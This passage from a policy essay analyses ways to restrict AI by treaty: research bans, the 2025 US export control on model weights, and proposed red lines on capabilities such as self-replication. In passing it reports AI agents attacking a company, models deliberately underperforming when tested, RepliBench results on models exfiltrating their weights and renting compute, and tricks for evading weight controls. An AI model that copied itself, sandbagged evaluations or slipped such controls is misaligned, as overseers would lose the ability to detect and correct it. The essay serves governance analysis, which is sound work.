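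An AI researcher may learn how much computation a method saves only by trying it, and so may already have made a forbidden discovery by the time they know, whereas a chemist can usually find out how toxic a substance is before making a tonne of it. The draft requires each government to set up a secure system for reporting and containing such "inadvertent discoveries".

### Why a compute ceiling needs a research ban

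Scher and colleagues think a compute ceiling would fail without Article VIII, partly because ordinary algorithmic progress would eventually force governments to monitor home computers. They aren't sure anyone could do that, and they think it would be wrong to try.

They also worry about sudden advances, which might come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer architecture cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at their threefold yearly rate. After another advance of that size, a developer could stay under the 10^24 FLOP ceiling while training a model that would previously have required 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice what DeepSeek used for V3. The largest unmonitored cluster could do two years' worth of training in about 100 days.

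Finally, an approach other than deep learning might succeed with far less computation. The draft would allow restrictions on such approaches, including AI modeled on the wiring of real brains, if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

Barnett agrees that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Measured rates of algorithmic progress support that view, although a ceiling as low as MIRI's seems likely to restrain AI for longer than that even without limits on research. This does not establish that governments could enforce such limits.

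### A list of approved techniques

Article IV backs up the research ban with a whitelist, the list of approved techniques that inspectors consult before a run above 10^22 FLOP.

A blacklist would instead name forbidden techniques and leave all others legal. A new technique would stay legal until officials learned about it and agreed to add it, and by adding it they would tell everybody that it works. Under a whitelist, a new technique would be forbidden from the start. Inspectors would only have to check whether it is on the list, not judge whether it is dangerous. An unlisted technique in a developer's code would also be evidence that somebody had been doing restricted research. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly permits four groups of purposes and forbids the rest.

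A whitelist's strictness depends on how finely it describes each technique, which the draft leaves open. An entry for "reinforcement learning" would approve many methods, including some that nobody has invented yet, while an entry for one exact piece of code would make developers ask permission for trivial changes. Data is a particular problem. Ho suspects that better data explains most of the recent gains in efficiency. The draft counts selecting and generating data as AI methods, and inspectors could look at a developer's data under supervision, but they might struggle to recognize data that was unusually good for training.

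The whitelist also can't prevent researchers from discovering a new technique. In the experiment that Ho cites, the transformer's advantage was already clear at 10^15 FLOP. An H100 can do that much arithmetic in about a second, and the whitelist applies only to runs ten million times larger.

To prevent discoveries, governments would have to keep track of researchers. Article IX suggests interviews coordinated by the technical body, monitoring of where former AI researchers work, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors to six well-known models and raised the figure to allow for companies that publish less. The number who matter most may be in the hundreds. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical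 knowledge.

MIRI points to the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work after the Cold War. A similar program could employ AI researchers who lost their jobs because of the treaty. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers for a secret program without anyone noticing. He also warns that states may refuse to let inspectors into classified research programs, and that rivals would remain suspicious even if no such programs existed.

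Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large projects, but the agencies could miss a few people working on an alternative to deep learning, who might need only ordinary computers. Such a group would also stay under the compute ceiling, so neither half of the treaty offers much protection against it.

### Bans on a particular design

A treaty could also prohibit building a particular kind of system. Scher and colleagues considered prohibiting only machine learning but decided against it, because researchers might make rapid progress with other methods that didn't meet the definition. Their own definition of AI covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. They admit that this definition may be too broad, and that it shouldn't apply to spellcheckers.

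Their ban on distributed training is narrower and covers methods that would let somebody develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. A developer could get around it by claiming a different purpose for the work. Training that tolerates slow connections also tolerates broken ones, which is useful inside a single company, and one of the 2026 papers that Barnett cites as progress in this area is about "resilient" pre-training. The same algorithm could serve a legal project and a secret one, so the Research Controls division would have to prohibit both or rely on what the researchers say it is for.

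The ban on better chip manufacturing has a similar problem. More efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data center easier to hide. However, some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips. Inspectors can easily tell the finished chips apart, but an improvement to a shared process could benefit both, so a strict reading of Article VIII could hold back smartphones too.

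Autonomy is harder still to define. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A ban on that combination would still allow systems with any two of the three. But much of a system's autonomy comes from software outside the model. A short program can feed a model's output back to it, connect it to tools and let it run until it finishes a task. A developer could sell a model that only answers questions and let customers add the program. To prevent this, the treaty would have to cover any model that could work autonomously once somebody added such software, which would make it a ban on a capability.

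### AI research done by AI

In principle, Article VIII's ban on certain research already covers research done by AI systems. Enforcing it against them would be difficult, because interviews and employment records only reveal what people are doing. Barnett expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to be far less effective once AI can automate their work. AI research agents also run on inference, which MIRI's training ceiling doesn't limit.

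The draft's exemption for existing models also assumes they can't speed up work on superintelligence much, which now looks doubtful. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

A treaty banning AI-automated AI research would have to define it. The most obvious measure is the share of the work that AI does. Anthropic has published two such figures for Claude, its family of models. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May. A September post on measuring the pace of AI development reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1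 percent in February. A ban on letting AI do more than half the work would have applied to Anthropic under the first measure but not the second.

Claude did the work behind the 26 percent figure under human supervision, so "led" does not mean it worked alone. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who had led what. That may be good enough for tracking a trend inside one company, but a rival government would hardly accept it as proof of compliance. A company could also change its score by dividing projects into different tasks, without changing how it works.

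A second definition would cover only research that AI does without human direction. It would exclude the work of OpenAI's "automated research intern", because people still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached this goal. Help Net Security reported that month that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

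This definition allows ordinary tools, but a company could satisfy it with very little human involvement. One employee might approve a hundred experiments every morning without understanding any of them. To prevent this, a treaty would have to specify how much the person must understand or decide, and inspectors would have to judge whether approvals were genuine.

The third possibility is to limit the computation that AI systems spend on AI research. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could produce roughly 135 billion tokens with 10^22 FLOP, far more text than any human research team could write. To restrict AI research effectively, a limit would have to be much lower than that, or also count the computation used in experiments that the AI system runs. It would also become less effective as better models got more research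 out of each FLOP.

Inspectors would also need to know which computation was going into AI research. According to Barnett, governments could monitor inference either by looking for forbidden workloads or by verifying that chips run only approved models that aren't dangerous. With the second method, inspectors wouldn't have to recognize research, but somebody would have to decide which models are too weak to do it. This method would also have to cover the small clusters that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored.

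### From an open letter to a speed limit

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies had endorsed the letter.

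The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Governments could do everything the signatories ask and still let companies automate research without limit. But a ban would need the same tools, since nobody can enforce a limit on automated research without a way to measure it.

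In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and thought that a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. His essay isn't a draft ban, and he specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to set voluntary standards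 in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Congressman Ro Khanna replied that this didn't go nearly far enough. In a video, he called for a ban on AI that can improve itself, exceed human capability and escape control (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026), but his written post asked for a pause instead. A law would have to choose between a ban and a pause. It would also have to define self-improvement, since a company that uses AI to write training code might already be covered.

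Amodei made a more specific proposal on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined principles for American legislation. They included "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after it finished training a frontier model before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. He suggested narrow exceptions for safety and alignment testing, according to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait.

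Making companies wait before they use a new model for capabilities research avoids the need to measure how much of the work AI does. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days. Its newest model could help with that research for 30 days before a successor arrived if the wait were 90 days, or for 106 days under Anthropic's 14-day wait. If development sped up until a new model took less than 90 days, the 90-day wait would prevent any model from helping to build its immediate successor.

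Older models could keep working during the 90-day waiting period, so the rule would slow automated research without stopping it. Its effect would also depend on when the waiting period begins. A company might declare a model finished to start the 90 days, then continue post-training it. If lawmakers followed the European Commission's guidelines, under which a developer's changes to its own model don't create a new one, the improved version could start work on day 91.

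Another of Amodei's principles is closer to a prohibition. According to NTV, it would let authorities stop the training or use of extremely capable models that fail to meet safety standards. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Congressman Greg Casar responded that slowing down isn't enough and promoted a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

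Enforcing a speed limit would require evaluators who could see what a company's models were working on. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises the companies for letting evaluators in but writes that they haven't provided the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Companies would probably be even more reluctant to give that access to inspectors from a rival country.

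### Objections to banning research

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they defend the ban as necessary and hope that it can be narrow, with little effect outside AI. Article VIII would also ban teaching and publishing prohibited research. In a footnote, they suggest that governments consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

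The main precedent they cite is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made all data about producing atomic weapons, fissionable material and nuclear power "restricted data" unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided they were safe to publish. Such information is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out alone. The rule resembles a whitelist because it forbids disclosure until officials allow it.

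Nobody knows whether the rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech. An American law to implement Article VIII would probably face the same challenge, and the result is hard to predict from the act.

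AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that weaken the precedent. Secrecy is harder to maintain for AI because, as Scher and colleagues concede, private companies already have much of the relevant knowledge. It is also more important. Somebody who learns how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, but a better training method reduces the number of chips an AI developer needs, so a leak would also undermine the controls on hardware.

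The draft's other precedents include American controls on cryptography, which lasted until 1996, and the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Biologists could tell from that description whether an experiment was allowed, but an AI researcher often couldn't tell from Article VIII.

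Another objection is that a ban would obstruct safety research. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, and Article VIII has no express exemption for them. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, whereas today's are an "almost endless gold mine". MIRI's draft would let researchers keep studying existing models, which partly answers this objection, but they couldn't test whether their methods worked on stronger ones.

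Some companies also hope to use AI to do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues think that would be an irresponsible gamble, because early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy enough to work on it. Amodei's exceptions would allow at least some of this work during the waiting period. But the exceptions would also give companies a reason to describe capabilities research as alignment research, and evaluators would need considerable expertise to tell the difference.

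A ban might also restrict ordinary coding tools. A limit on the share of code that AI writes would apply to much of the programming at an AI company, including work on its billing system. Amodei's waiting period mostly avoids this problem because engineers could keep using older models. Article VIII avoids it in theory because it restricts research based on its likely results, whatever tools people use.

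Enforcing either rule, however, would require knowing what people ask their coding tools to do. Many companies already monitor requests for signs that a user is trying to make biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues aren't sure how thorough this is. AI research looks much more like everyday programming than weapons work does, so similar monitoring would probably miss a lot of it or flag many innocent programmers.

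## Model weights: the United States export control of January 2025

Model weights are easier to identify than a research technique because they are a file that somebody stores or sends. The Biden administration put some weights under export control in its last full week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added them, as entry 4E091, to the American list of goods and technology that may need an export license.

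The Bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said it chose the weights rather than another part of a model because the design and code are often public, and engineers can often reconstruct them with much less effort than it takes to train new weights. A thief can also copy weights and send them anywhere instantly.

### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10^26 operations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Fine-tuning counted toward the total but collecting data did not, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Executive Order 14110 used the same threshold but only required developers to report such models.

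Sending controlled weights to any country required a license or an exception. The conditions are in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in a database of AI laws. Companies based in the United States or 18 listed partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, could receive weights without a license if they kept them in a highly secure facility outside China and other restricted destinations. For companies based anywhere else, the Bureau would normally refuse a license.

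American law can also treat showing technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export. The framework made an exception for permanent employees of companies based in the listed places. Without it, an American laboratory might have needed a license to share model weights with its own foreign engineers.

The control extended to weights that foreigners had trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules. This made its scope very broad, because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips.

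Published weights needed no license, and neither did closed weights that were no great advance on published ones. To apply this exclusion, officials needed two numbers. Let C be the operations used to train a closed model, and P the operations needed to train a model as capable, on widely used benchmarks, as the best published one. The closed model was controlled only if

C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ P

If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the rule did not control the export of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26. This exclusion makes sense, since there is little point in guarding weights that are no better than ones anyone can download. But it compares amounts of computation rather than the models themselves. Suppose a developer used a very efficient method to train an excellent model with 5 × 10^25 operations, then published it. The exclusion's limit could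 then be no higher than 5 × 10^25. Read literally, the rule would still have controlled an older closed model trained with 2 × 10^26, even if it was worse than the published one.

The framework put no new limits on using a model through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. A company that couldn't obtain a model's weights could therefore still pay to use the model.

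The framework never took full effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. AGORA now lists the framework as defunct. The American controls on chips don't depend on it, because they began with separate rules in 2022. 4E091 is still useful as a detailed attempt to define weights in law, but it is not a guide to what exporters must do today.

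### One model through the rule

Suppose a Californian company trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, when matching the best published model would take 10^26. The model's weights are controlled. A Japanese customer with a secure data center in Japan can receive a copy without a license. An Indian customer would probably be refused a license, but can use the model through the API. The table shows how the control applies when people modify the model.

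| Change | Operations behind the new weights | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| The Japanese firm fine-tunes its copy with 10^24 operations | 2.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
| It then compresses the result | 2.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
| It merges the result with a published model | At least 2.01 × 10^26 | Probably |
| The Indian firm trains a small model on the original's answers | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| The Californian company publishes the original | 2 × 10^26 | No |

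The Japanese firm would need a license to send its fine-tuned version of the weights to India, even if it claimed that fine-tuning had turned them into a new, Japanese product. Under a note in the framework, controlled foreign-made weights include those modified by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques".

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits. It requires no retraining, and the smaller file is easier to steal. Facilities that held controlled weights had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If the weights could get out through a connection within six months, it had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed one, such as an API. For a file the size of DeepSeek-V3's, about 1,250 gigabytes, the six-month threshold is roughly 80 kilobytes a second. Compressing each weight from 16 bits to 4 would shrink the file to about 310 gigabytes,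 which could leave at that speed in six or seven weeks. A speed limit calculated for the original file is therefore too high unless the compressed copy counts as the same weights.

Merging combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them. The words "other techniques" probably cover merging, but the note sets no minimum share that must come from the controlled model, so a file that took 1 percent of its values from a controlled model and 99 percent from a public one might still be controlled.

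The Indian firm's small model is a product of distillation. Distillation offers a way under a compute limit, and it also gets around a control on weights, because the firm never has the original file and copies none of its numbers. A treaty could extend the definition to models trained on a controlled model's outputs, but that might cover many ordinary products. In an August 2026 letter on open-weight models, Microsoft (2026) defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, and asks governments to address the unlawful extraction of value from closed models through targeted laws and contracts. That distinction protects the developer's property but does little to reduce danger, since a small model trained with permission can do as much harm as one trained without it.

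Publishing the original model would remove it from control. It could also raise P to about 2 × 10^26, and rivals' closed models trained with less compute than that would then no longer need a license.

Under the framework, data centers that the Bureau had approved in countries outside the listed group could not train a controlled model from scratch, but they could fine-tune one with up to 25 percent of the operations used for the original. A company could change a model's abilities a great deal within that allowance. In this example it is 5 × 10^25 operations, about 15 times what DeepSeek used to train V3 and 500 times the limit on post-training in MIRI's draft.

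### When two files hold the same weights

The simplest way to identify a file is with a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single weight in the last decimal place produces a different hash, so anybody could evade a ban that listed forbidden files by their hashes.

Inspectors could instead measure how close two sets of weights are. This would catch light fine-tuning and most compression, which leave the numbers near their old values. But someone can also move the numbers around without changing what the model does. A simple two-layer network turns an input x into an output y like this:

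y = W₂ f(W₁x)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and f is a fixed function that acts on each number separately. Now let Q be a permutation, a table that only changes the order of a list, and Qᵀ the one that restores it. Then

y = (W₂Qᵀ) f(QW₁x)

gives the same output for every input. The new network has its weights in different places, and a comparison position by position would find little in common. An inspector who suspected the trick could try to match up the two networks' parts again, though further training would make that harder.

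4E091 mostly avoided these problems by relying on a file's ancestry, meaning the training behind it, however different the numbers looked. Ancestry is difficult to disguise from someone with complete records, but whoever downloads a modified model may have none. The NTIA, a federal agency, noted in a 2024 report on open models that customizing a model takes far less skill and computing power than training one, and that merging models or pruning them (removing some of the weights) requires no new data. A popular model can therefore have thousands of descendants, many with several parents. An ancestry rule also covers descendants that are no longer dangerous, such as a version so heavily pruned that it barely works.

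A ban could avoid that by judging each file on what it can do. But a file's present behavior is a poor guide to what someone could turn it into. The NTIA warned that people can strip the safeguards from an open model by fine-tuning it and then distribute the result. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause a catastrophe, even if it couldn't cause one unmodified. That is the right test of danger, but to apply it an inspector would have to predict the results of modifications that nobody has tried.

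Ancestry seems the most workable starting point for a treaty, with an exemption for descendants that tests show to be harmless. It would still not cover distilled models or independently trained dangerous models.

### Holding, transferring and publishing

4E091 restricted transfers, so an American company could keep controlled weights in the United States indefinitely and run them for its own purposes. It could also publish them, since the security rules for data centers expressly did not prevent "intentional publication". The word "intentional" suggests that the rules would not have excused a theft or leak.

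*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the framework set out to control weights and then exempted most of them. The objection is fair if one counts models. But the exemption did little harm to security while the best published models were well behind the best closed ones, because the Bureau wanted to protect the closed ones. A similar exemption would be much more damaging in a ban. If a treaty forbade companies to transfer a dangerous model but exempted published weights, a company could make its model exempt by publishing the weights.

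Once a model is public, a ban on transfer applies to every download and every copy passed from one person to another. Governments could make the large hosting sites remove the files, which would put off casual users, but they could do little about people who already had a copy and shared it privately.

A ban on publishing model weights is easiest to enforce before release, when it binds one company that officials can find. Once a model's weights are published, they can't be made secret again, though the ban can still forbid people to repost them or publish new versions. Like a ban on research, it would also face a free-speech challenge in the United States. *The Open Weight Paradox* describes the legal protection of computer code there as a real barrier.

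Only a ban on possessing weights applies directly to the copies that people keep after a release. It is also the most intrusive ban, because enforcing it means searching private computers. A loose definition also does the most harm to innocent people under this ban. A company that exports a model usually knows where it came from, but a student with a merged and compressed model may not know that it was made partly from a forbidden one. A fair law would have to punish only people who knew, and prosecutors would have to prove that they did.

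These bans also assume that a person controls each copy. Barnett warns that future AI systems may be able to obtain computing power and copy their own weights to new servers. A government could order a server's owner to erase such a copy, but the owner might not know it was there, and the system might already have made another.

### Deletion and delay

If a state has trained a dangerous model and kept it private, a ban on holding the model would require the state to delete it. Barnett thinks the state might have no feasible way to prove to others that no copies remain, even if none do. Developers normally train a large model by running many copies of its weights on different chips, and they save partly trained versions, called checkpoints, along the way. So dozens of copies may exist before training ends.

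Tamper-proof records of the training run would help but would not be enough. A side-channel attack, which recovers secret data from physical traces of a computation such as a chip's power use, might recover weights from hardware meant to keep them from being extracted. Barnett points out that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief, because the developer has the hardware. Inspectors can watch a state erase a drive, but they can't tell from that whether the state has a copy on another drive they have never seen.

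He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He advises that training such a model should at least lead to monitoring of what the developer runs and continued surveillance in case the weights leave, though a copy may have left before the surveillance started. An order to delete still has some value without proof of compliance, because it reduces the number of copies that thieves could reach, and a government that kept one would need its engineers to stay silent. These benefits would probably not persuade a rival that feared the model to disarm.

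The argument for controlling weights anyway is that it gives people time to prepare. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to slow the spread of each generation of models so that people could understand the risks and develop protections before the weights spread worldwide. For instance, a company with a few months' warning of a model good at finding security flaws could repair its software first. Barnett himself thinks the authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading further if a developer has shared them with only a small group, although confirming that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

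A control on model weights delays access to a model's abilities only until somebody else trains an equally good model. Epoch AI found that the best models' abilities become widely available within about a year, which suggests that the delay would be short. 4E091 was written with this in mind and was meant to lapse as published models caught up. The delay could last longer under a treaty that also stopped new training, because fewer developers could produce an equivalent model. Even then, every government with a copy of the weights would have to keep it safe indefinitely, and one leak would end the delay. Barnett concludes that avoiding training a dangerous model would cost far less than containing it afterward.

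## Dangerous capabilities: the red lines proposed since 2024

A treaty could also ban models based on what they can do, regardless of how they were trained or where their weights came from. Such a ban could cover distilled and independently trained models, which controls on weights do not cover. Campaigners call these proposed bans red lines, a term they also use for bans on particular uses, such as mass surveillance.

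Most of the wording of proposed red lines comes from three documents. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed five red lines in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In September 2025, two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The signatories want governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call doesn't list specific red lines. Its organizers give examples in a Q&A, but the campaign doesn't endorse any of them.

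Three months later, 76 experts discussed possible red lines at a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London that year. The Future Society's February 2026 report on the session, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, lists ideas that won notable support but not full consensus.

### Abilities, behavior and use

The campaign sorts its examples into bans on uses and bans on "behaviors", which it explains as what AI systems can do. This explanation confuses what a system is able to do with what it actually does. A model that can write a computer virus but refuses every request for one would violate a ban on the ability but not a ban on the behavior.

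| Subject | Source | Operative words | What the line restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication and self-improvement | IDAIS | "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | What a system can do |
| | Global Call | "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" | What a system can do |
| | The Future Society | "autonomous real-time updating of model weights" | What a system does |
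| Weapons | IDAIS | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" | What a system does |
| | Global Call | "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" | What a system does |
| | The Future Society | "information or instructions that can assist malicious actors" | What a system does |
| Cyberattack | IDAIS | "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses" | What a system can do |
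| | Global Call | "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" | What people do with it |
| | The Future Society | "capability for steganographic communication and collusion" | What a system can do |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A strict reader could take the weapons lines as bans on ability, since a model that would help if somebody removed its safeguards might still "facilitate" a weapon. The Global Call's line on cyberattack prohibits people from releasing certain agents without controls, but it identifies those agents by their abilities. Under this line, a company could build such an agent and keep it, or perhaps release it to a few vetted customers.

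The Athens experts counted AI that plans and carries out cyberattacks on its own among the unacceptable risks. But the red lines they discussed under that heading concern steganography (hiding messages inside innocent-looking text) and models' access to sensitive data. Neither would forbid a model that attacked power stations without hiding messages, although the experts separately discussed keeping AI from directly controlling such infrastructure.

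IDAIS also wants no system to "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This would ban a behavior that is hard to test for. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, suggests defining such an action as one that leaves a system substantially more capable of achieving its goals in future. Installing a useful program might meet that definition. The article describes self-replication as easier to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

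### Replication "without explicit human authorization"

Companies routinely copy their models. A company may run thousands of copies at once to serve its customers, and its engineers may let an AI agent start more when demand rises. The words "without explicit human authorization" seem intended to keep such copying legal.

Conditions about human approval suit a ban on behavior, because an inspector could find a copy that a system had started and check whether anybody had approved it. They are much less useful in a ban on ability, because permission doesn't change what a model knows how to do. If an agent can rent a server, move its weights there and start itself up when an engineer tells it to, it has the skills to do the same unasked. Read literally, the Global Call's red line would therefore forbid almost any system that can copy itself.

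A developer could reply that the model has the skills but the whole system can't use them, because only a person can unlock the weights. The red line would then regulate security, so the same model could be legal in a guarded data center and illegal on a rented server. This is probably the most useful reading, since developers can build locks and inspectors can test them, but it offers no protection once the weights are public.

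IDAIS's version is stricter because it requires human "approval and assistance". If an engineer tells an agent to copy itself to fifty servers and the agent does so without help, it has shown the ability that IDAIS proposes to forbid, because the engineer approved the copying but didn't assist with it. Under the Global Call's wording, the engineer's instruction might be enough to make the copying permissible.

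Neither text specifies who may give approval, so a criminal who steals a model could explicitly authorize it to spread across the internet. A treaty would need to limit who can give approval and specify whether one approval can cover a thousand copies or only one.

IDAIS counts "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities" as replication, so its red line also covers AI research automated by AI. A company could answer that its engineers approve and assist with all of that work, which again raises the question of how much human involvement is enough.

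In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to measure how well models can replicate themselves. It divided replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights out, installing them on a new machine, and staying there. It gave five models 20 kinds of task, each covering a piece of the process. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds, and on nine when given the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of replicating themselves.

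In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, the institute reported success rates above 60 percent for two newer models, though it thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. The tests measured whether models could do the task when told to, not whether they would try it unprompted. Much stronger models have come out since, so neither result is reassuring about today's models.

The scoring rule makes a large difference. If a model's attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is

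1 − (1 − p)^10

A model that succeeds on only about 7 percent of independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Counting one success in ten as a pass would be generous for a coding assistant, but one successful copy may be enough for a system to replicate. On the other hand, a full replication requires every stage to work in turn. A model with an 80 percent chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four about 41 percent of the time. A treaty that bans systems "able" to replicate would have to specify the tasks, the number of attempts and the success rate, and none of the three documents does.

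A model that fails a test for a capability may still have it. Better prompts, tools or further training may bring it out later. A model may also perform worse on purpose when it detects a test, and the Athens experts noted that advanced systems have already done this.

### Help with weapons, and compared with what

International law already forbids much of what the red lines on weapons describe. Neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor the Biological Weapons Convention has an exception for work done with AI. A government that used a model to develop a nerve agent for war would violate the chemical convention, just as it would if it had used only human chemists.

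The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions don't cover a model that could help someone make a weapon but hasn't done so. Its weights are not a toxic chemical, a microbe or a munition, and under the general purpose criterion even a deadly chemical is legal for a permitted purpose. The Global Call's red line forbids AI systems to "violate" the two conventions, but this adds little because the conventions bind states and a model can't be a party to them. The red line's ban on deploying systems that facilitate weapons development is new, and it needs its own definition.

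Several of the Athens experts wanted to attach the AI rule to the existing conventions through the courts rather than negotiate a new treaty, which they feared might be weaker. This would save time, and nearly every country already belongs to the chemical weapons treaty. But a court could more easily find that a company had assisted a weapons program than that the company's model was unlawful because of what it might do. States may also reject an interpretation they didn't agree to, as Russia did with one on aerosols of anesthetic drugs.

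The Future Society's example of compliance with the Athens line on weapons is a model with technical guardrails that stop it from producing formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that could be used to make a chemical or biological agent. Taken literally, this would stop an AI chemistry tutor from giving the formula for chlorine. The line's reference to "malicious actors" makes purpose relevant again, but a model usually can't verify who its user is.

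The word "substantially" in the IDAIS red line excludes trivial help and implies a comparison with what people could do without the AI. An uplift study makes that comparison by giving two similar groups the same task and letting only one use the model. The Athens experts recommended such studies for measuring manipulation, with a third condition in which the AI works alone. Researchers can also use this method to study help with weapons, provided the tasks are harmless and require similar skills.

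Even with a perfect study, the drafters of a red line would have to choose how to measure a model's help. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises novices' chance of success from 1 percent to 5 percent and specialists' from 40 percent to 60 percent. The novices' chance has risen fivefold but by only four percentage points, while the specialists' has risen by half, or twenty points. If a thousand novices and ten specialists tried, the model would lead to about forty more successes among the novices and two among the specialists. The help to novices would be the first to exceed a limit on the ratio, whereas the help to specialists would be the first to exceed a limit on the difference.

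The baseline matters just as much. If researchers compare each new model with the models people already have, a series of small improvements could add up without any one of them counting as substantial. If three successive models each raised the chance of success by 30 percent, together they would more than double it. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the baseline, for example at what people could do with textbooks and a search engine but no AI. Many existing models might then be over the limit, including some that anyone can download.

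### The developers' own thresholds

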